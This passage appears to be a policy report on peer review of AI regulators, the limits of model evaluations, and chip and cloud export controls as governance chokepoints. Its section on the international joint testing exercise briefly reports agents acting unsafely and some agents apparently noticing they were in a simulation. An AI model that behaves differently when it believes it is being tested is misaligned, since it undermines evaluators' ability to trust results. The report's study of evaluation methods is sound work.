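A regulator can only catch dangerous models if its tests work, and the science of testing is young. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates each model's "50% time horizon". This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says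 it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so success or failure on a single one changes a model's score on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points.

A model's estimated time horizon also depends on how the test results are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If an international standard required extra safeguards above a time horizon of 20 hours, for example, two competent regulators could disagree about whether the same model had crossed that threshold.

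National AI institutes have been trying to make their tests more consistent. Ten of them, counting the European Union's, belong to a network first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". In their first joint exercise, members tested a model on two software platforms and compared how their methods affected the results. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

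The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. Every member except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases and another in about 23%. Some of the failures were unrelated to safety, because agents often could not complete even harmless tasks.

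The exercise was meant to test methods more than models, and it found several problems that would trouble a peer reviewer:

- AI judges and human judges disagreed on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the AI judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient.
- Human judges sometimes disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor.
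- In a few cases an agent appeared to realise that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour might have been different in real use.
- In a separate set of hacking tests, one model solved about 67% of the problems in one collection and about 10% in another.
- Repeating a test often changed the result. Another model both succeeded and failed on 45 of 79 problems when it tried each of them ten times.

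A regulator that ran one set of tests once could therefore easily clear a model that another regulator would block. The models in the exercise are now out of date, but regulators would still need to repeat tests on better models and agree on what counts as a failure.

The usual reply is that peer reviewers should judge the regulator and leave it to judge the models. They could ask whether the regulator repeats its tests, checks AI judges against human ones and states how uncertain its results are. They can now compare its answers with the network's first guidance for evaluators. The network finished this guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model to show its full abilities and keep records.

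This makes the reviewers' job much easier, but it moves them back towards the FATF's old method of checking procedures without knowing whether they worked. Retesting a few models would limit that problem.

### Eighteen doublings between reviews

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. The FATF's six-year cycle would leave time for 18 such doublings:

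*72 months ÷ 4 months = 18 doublings*

*2¹⁸ = 262,144*

At that rate, if models could do an hour of expert work at the first review, their successors could do more than a century of full-time work by the next. The trend may well end before then, but reviews would be too slow even if it ended soon. In the ten months that Singapore waited for its report, the tasks models could do would become nearly six times as long, so such a report could describe a regulator preparing for models that developers had already replaced.

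Peer reviewers would be assessing a regulator, whose legal powers and staff change much more slowly than AI does. If they found that the regulator could not block the release of an AI model, that would stay true until parliament changed the law, but a finding that its tests are good enough might be out of date within a year.

Reviewers could therefore examine the law every few years and follow up the rest continuously. Each year the regulator would report how many frontier models developers had released, how many it had tested, what it had made developers fix, and which serious incidents it had missed. A major incident or a new dangerous capability would trigger an extra review. The Hiroshima framework already provides for yearly reports, and the World Internet Conference plans to publish its own report annually. The Conference published this year's report within three months of its cut-off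 date, partly because it relied on public documents and didn't have to arrange visits.

Yearly follow-up would still leave three doublings between reports. It would also keep a small group of experts very busy.

### Secret evidence and rival reviewers

The most useful evidence about a regulator's results would often be the hardest to share. For example, a file on a model that can help make biological weapons might contain the testers' questions and the tricks that got past the model's safeguards. In a piece that AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold such details. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers might train later models on the test questions, making the results meaningless.

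FATF review teams mix officials from rival states, but it is very hard to imagine the United States letting a Chinese official read its file on an unreleased model, or China letting an American official do the same. Even cooperation on test methods has a political side. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, says the United States participates in the network, which does not include China, partly to "counter authoritarian influence".

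Trager and colleagues propose reviewing regulators instead of companies. This would help because reviewers can learn a lot from a regulator's file even if the most dangerous pages are removed. For example, they could see that the regulator found a problem on 3 March, told the developer on 5 March and confirmed the repair on 2 April, without seeing the test questions. This would not show whether the test was any good, so a laboratory trusted by both the reviewers and the country under review would have to check that separately.

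The reviewed government could veto individual reviewers and make the rest read files in a secure room. Reviewers would need to choose the files themselves from a complete list of the models the government had examined, so that it couldn't show them only its successes. If it refused, they would at least have a reason to lower its grade.

### Too few peers

The FATF can draw assessors from its 40 members and from the members of its regional bodies, nearly all of which have banks to supervise. But only a few countries host frontier AI developers. If only those countries supplied reviewers, the same few governments would grade one another repeatedly. Each could be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, or mark down a rival in retaliation for a poor grade.

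But a country can learn to test models without building them. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks in the third joint exercise, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Officials from such countries could review an American or Chinese regulator with less fear of giving away their own companies' secrets. However, they may have little experience regulating a frontier developer, and their governments may not want to offend a country whose AI their businesses depend on.

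Wagman's panels would widen the choice of reviewers further by including people who know how AI systems fail because they built them. But strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people, because many of them own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Academics and independent testers have fewer such ties, but they often rely on developers for access to models.

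The existing network could try peer review on a small scale by having its members assess one another's testing institutes. The members already share methods, and none would have to show its files to China. The trial would show whether two review teams give the same institute the same grade.

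## Whether AI has a chokepoint like dollar clearing

A fair review of a country's AI regulator would put little pressure on its government unless a bad grade harmed the country. A bad FATF grade does, largely because banks everywhere need accounts in New York to move dollars. No part of the AI industry gives one government quite the same leverage over others. Advanced chips and rented computing power come closest, but cutting a country off from chips takes years to have its full effect, and the United States alone sets most of the rules.

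### What makes dollar clearing coercive

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union made it illegal to serve them, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

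Their account and the mechanics of dollar payments suggest five tests for a chokepoint:

- *Few hubs.* A small number of large banks in New York clear most of the world's dollar payments.
- *No close substitute.* An importer can offer another currency, but many sellers want dollars.
- *Continuous need.* A country that made thousands of payments yesterday has to make thousands more today.
- *Visible use.* Payment messages name the payer and the recipient, so a bank can see whom it is serving.
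- *Private firms that fear punishment.* Banks drop risky customers unprompted to avoid fines.

The table applies these tests to five parts of the AI industry. The scores are rough judgments.

| | Few hubs | No close substitute | Continuous need | Visible use | Firms fear punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dollar clearing** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chipmaking equipment | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
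| Advanced chips | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Cloud computing | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Access to leading models | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Access to consumer markets | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Chipmaking equipment is the most concentrated of the possible chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. But these machines last for many years, so a ban on new ones only slowly reduces how many chips a country can make. A ban also directly affects only the few countries that make advanced chips.

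Far more countries buy the chips themselves. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The seller loses sight of a chip after delivery, which weakens this chokepoint. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporter can neither take a chip back nor control what the buyer does with it.

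A company that runs its model on its own servers has much more control, because it can close a customer's account at once. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China. But a customer who loses access can switch to an open model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls on commercial technology, added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced the framework, and a new rule removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

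Control over access to consumers gives regulators the most leverage over companies that sell abroad. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A developer can avoid the fine by staying out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The fine is even less of a threat to a developer that serves only a home market outside the EU.

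### US chip controls in 2026

The United States has used advanced chips as a chokepoint since October 2022, when it restricted their export to China. It loosened the policy in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips China still cannot buy. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

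Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the new policy's conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and H200s that passed through the country on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Beijing had largely declined the access Washington offered because it wants companies to use domestic processors, whereas few finance ministers would turn down access to dollar clearing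 to promote a local alternative.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

Some banned chips may have reached China itself. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, diverted Nvidia chips there. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. His claim is weak evidence of smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

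On 16 November 2026, BIS moved to restrict the renting of advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to ship them to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

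If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 chips would need nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The limit allows research and smaller models, but not training a frontier model quickly. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would exceed the limit 800 times over.

The rule recreates part of the chain of checks in correspondent banking, because a chip supplier now has to find out how well a foreign data centre checks its customers. Holland & Knight report that if the data centre refuses to explain, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit also covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company.

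Suppliers have reason to take the rule seriously. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. On 17 November, Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee export compliance, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Obeying the rule may also cost Nvidia very little for now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If demand weakened, Nvidia would lose more revenue by obeying and have more reason to lobby for looser rules, as it did before the H200 decision.

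The rule also has something like a grey list. BIS now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. The United States chose the five countries itself, without peer review.

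Such pressure may already influence governments. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Megaspeed affair also gave Malaysia its own reasons to act, since the company used data centres there.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the bill has passed the House of Representatives. A court could decide that BIS needed the bill to become law before it acted.

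### Customer checks for computing power

Cloud computing is the part of the AI industry most like a bank account. The provider can cut off a customer at any time, and it already records how much computing each customer uses for billing. In 2023 Egan and Heim therefore proposed that the US government make cloud providers identify their largest customers, as banks do. Their scheme was meant to reveal dangerous AI development anywhere, including in the United States, and to close gaps in export controls.

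Suppose the government sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a start-up asks to rent 20,000 chips for three months. The scheme might then work like this:

1. The provider verifies who the start-up is and who owns it.
2. It works out how much computing the job will take from the number of chips and hours. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the start-up would pass the threshold in about two weeks and use six times that amount by the end.
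3. The provider tracks the start-up's use and gets a warning as the total nears the threshold.
4. If the start-up fits the government's description of a high-risk customer, the provider reports it to the Commerce Department.
5. The department can then tell the provider to refuse or end the service.

The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. It would also press other countries to adopt the same rules, because customers could otherwise move to providers in countries without them.

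Cloud providers may find such checks easier than banks do. A bank has many thousands of customers, most of them harmless, whereas very few companies can afford to rent 20,000 chips. A provider could spend weeks checking each of these companies without adding much to the cost of the rental.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers. They would keep records, verify what customers are doing, help protect models from theft, and cut off customers who break the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to run a model whose developer lacked a licence.

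Much of this looks feasible with data that providers already have. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Providers also cannot yet confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test unless they see the developer's code and data. A regulator could learn from customer checks that a large training run was under way and who was behind it, but would still have to find out whether the model was safe.

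A customer could try to evade the checks by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres as one. A customer could also hide behind a shell company, as launderers do. For example, a Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia through a Delaware company, and the data centre's operator would struggle to find out who owned that company because the United States no longer makes American companies report their owners.

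The biggest gap is that several leading developers own their hardware. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, no outside provider can check who the customer is or refuse the job. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might also have to monitor themselves and keep records, but leave the details to later research. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of computing power internal.

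A law could easily require these companies to keep the same records, but they would then be reporting on themselves. Inspectors could check the reports against chip purchases and electricity bills. Ansari notes that electricity use can reveal a large cluster of chips but does not by itself distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling.

Counters built into the chips would give inspectors better evidence by recording how many operations each chip had done. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Inspectors would therefore wait five and a half to eight years, and a determined government might still find a way to tamper with the counters.

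### What a cut-off country keeps

Losing access to dollar clearing would disrupt a country sooner than losing access to Nvidia's chips. If every New York bank closed the accounts it holds for the country's banks, importers would have trouble paying for goods the next day. If Nvidia stopped selling to the country, its existing data centres would keep running just as well, probably for several years.

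American law reaches some chips after delivery. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre needs permission to start using its existing chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that wants more American chips has good reason to ask for permission. But the United States cannot switch off chips already delivered, so a data centre that has given up on buying more can ignore the rule.

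Models are even harder to withhold. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back, and the copies work without its permission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The length of task that AI can complete doubles in about that time, so a country limited to open models would have AI that could do tasks about half as long. That could hurt some of its software companies, but it would seldom make a government rewrite its laws.

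Supporters of chip controls reply that a country needs a steady supply of new chips to stay at the frontier. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, a country that had just enough chips today and got no more would have only a sixteenth of what it needed after two years. Several leading open models also come from Chinese developers who need more chips, so tighter controls could make open models fall further behind. A developer would struggle to hide tens of thousands of smuggled chips, because they need a large building and as much electricity as a town.

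This is a strong argument about which country will lead in AI, but a weaker one about safety. The harm a model can do depends on its own capabilities, even if better models exist elsewhere. Suppose training a model that can help make a biological weapon takes 64,000 chips today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. In three years it would take 8,000, and a country that already had that many could train such a model without buying any more. Controls would have delayed the danger by three years, which is valuable if other governments use the time to prepare.

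Even a chokepoint that can be partly evaded could influence some governments. Many governments change their laws to get off the grey list even though its measured costs are modest. Malaysia wants to host large data centres, so slower or more expensive access to chips might make it supervise those data centres properly. The same pressure probably wouldn't make China regulate its leading developers as another country wanted.

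### One gatekeeper or several

The United States can change its chip controls without asking any other government, and it has changed them often. In January 2025 it published a worldwide licensing system, then said four months later that it would not enforce the system. It began allowing H200 sales to China that December and restricted rented computing power 11 months after that.

Officials also disagree over what the controls are for. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, citing three people. BIS announced that the rule on rented computing had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split over whether to issue it.

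Frequent changes to export controls make it harder to use chips to promote safety standards. A grey-listed country knows which reforms will get it off the list. But China could test every model for dangerous capabilities and still not be allowed to buy Blackwell chips, because the United States mainly wants to keep its military and technological lead. The controls therefore give China no reason to regulate AI better.

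The United States could offer such a reason. Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell the most advanced chips only to buyers who agree to minimum standards. But a government that passed the required laws would have to trust that a later US administration would still supply the chips. It might also doubt that the United States would hold its own developers to the same standards.

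A group of countries could make a more credible promise. The Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, Japan makes other equipment and materials, South Korea makes much of the memory, Taiwan manufactures the processors, and American companies design most of them. If all five agreed to supply any country that met a published standard, no single government could quietly add conditions of its own. They would also need to agree on when to cut a country off, and any member with large sales there might object.

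Such a group is very unlikely to put pressure on the United States, its most powerful member, although in principle it could, because American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and the United States claims authority over many foreign-made machines that contain American technology. The group would therefore have little chance of enforcing a standard against the United States, though it could probably enforce one against smaller countries.

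### Whether controls create substitutes

Countries that the United States has shut out of dollar payments, or might shut out, have tried to build alternatives. Russia set up its own messaging system for banks after 2014, and China launched a system for cross-border payments in its currency in 2015. Neither has displaced the dollar, which was on one side of 89% of the world's currency trades in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. A payment system is useful only if the people you want to pay also use it, so a country cannot replace the dollar just by building good software.

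Chips are different because a chip works in a data centre regardless of which chips other countries buy. China could therefore replace Nvidia by solving very hard engineering problems, without persuading other countries to switch. It would also have to get its own developers to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's chips, but the Chinese government has considerable power over those developers.

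Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s helps Chinese chipmakers by leaving local developers with fewer alternatives. But Chinese companies have kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests domestic ones are still too slow or too scarce. This makes access to American chips valuable for now and gives China a strong reason to catch up.

Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on renting American chips to Chinese companies would push China to develop its own or look for computing power elsewhere. They preferred supervised renting, which would let the United States see how much computing power the companies used and cut them off if necessary. The November rule is narrower than a complete ban, because it allows use below the threshold and exempts systems that only recommend products or content. But Chinese developers who want to train large models now have less access to supervised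 chips, and so more reason to buy Chinese ones.

China can also respond with a chokepoint of its own, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need. On 17 November its commerce ministry threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if the United States kept the new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

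A few companies dominate chipmaking, so they could build safety controls into nearly all advanced chips. Ansari argues that the period in which this is possible is getting shorter. It may last about as long as it would take to develop those controls. Governments that want to use chips to enforce safety standards may therefore have only a few years to agree on the standards. Each time the United States uses its control over chips for military or commercial advantage, it gives other countries another reason to look for suppliers outside its control.
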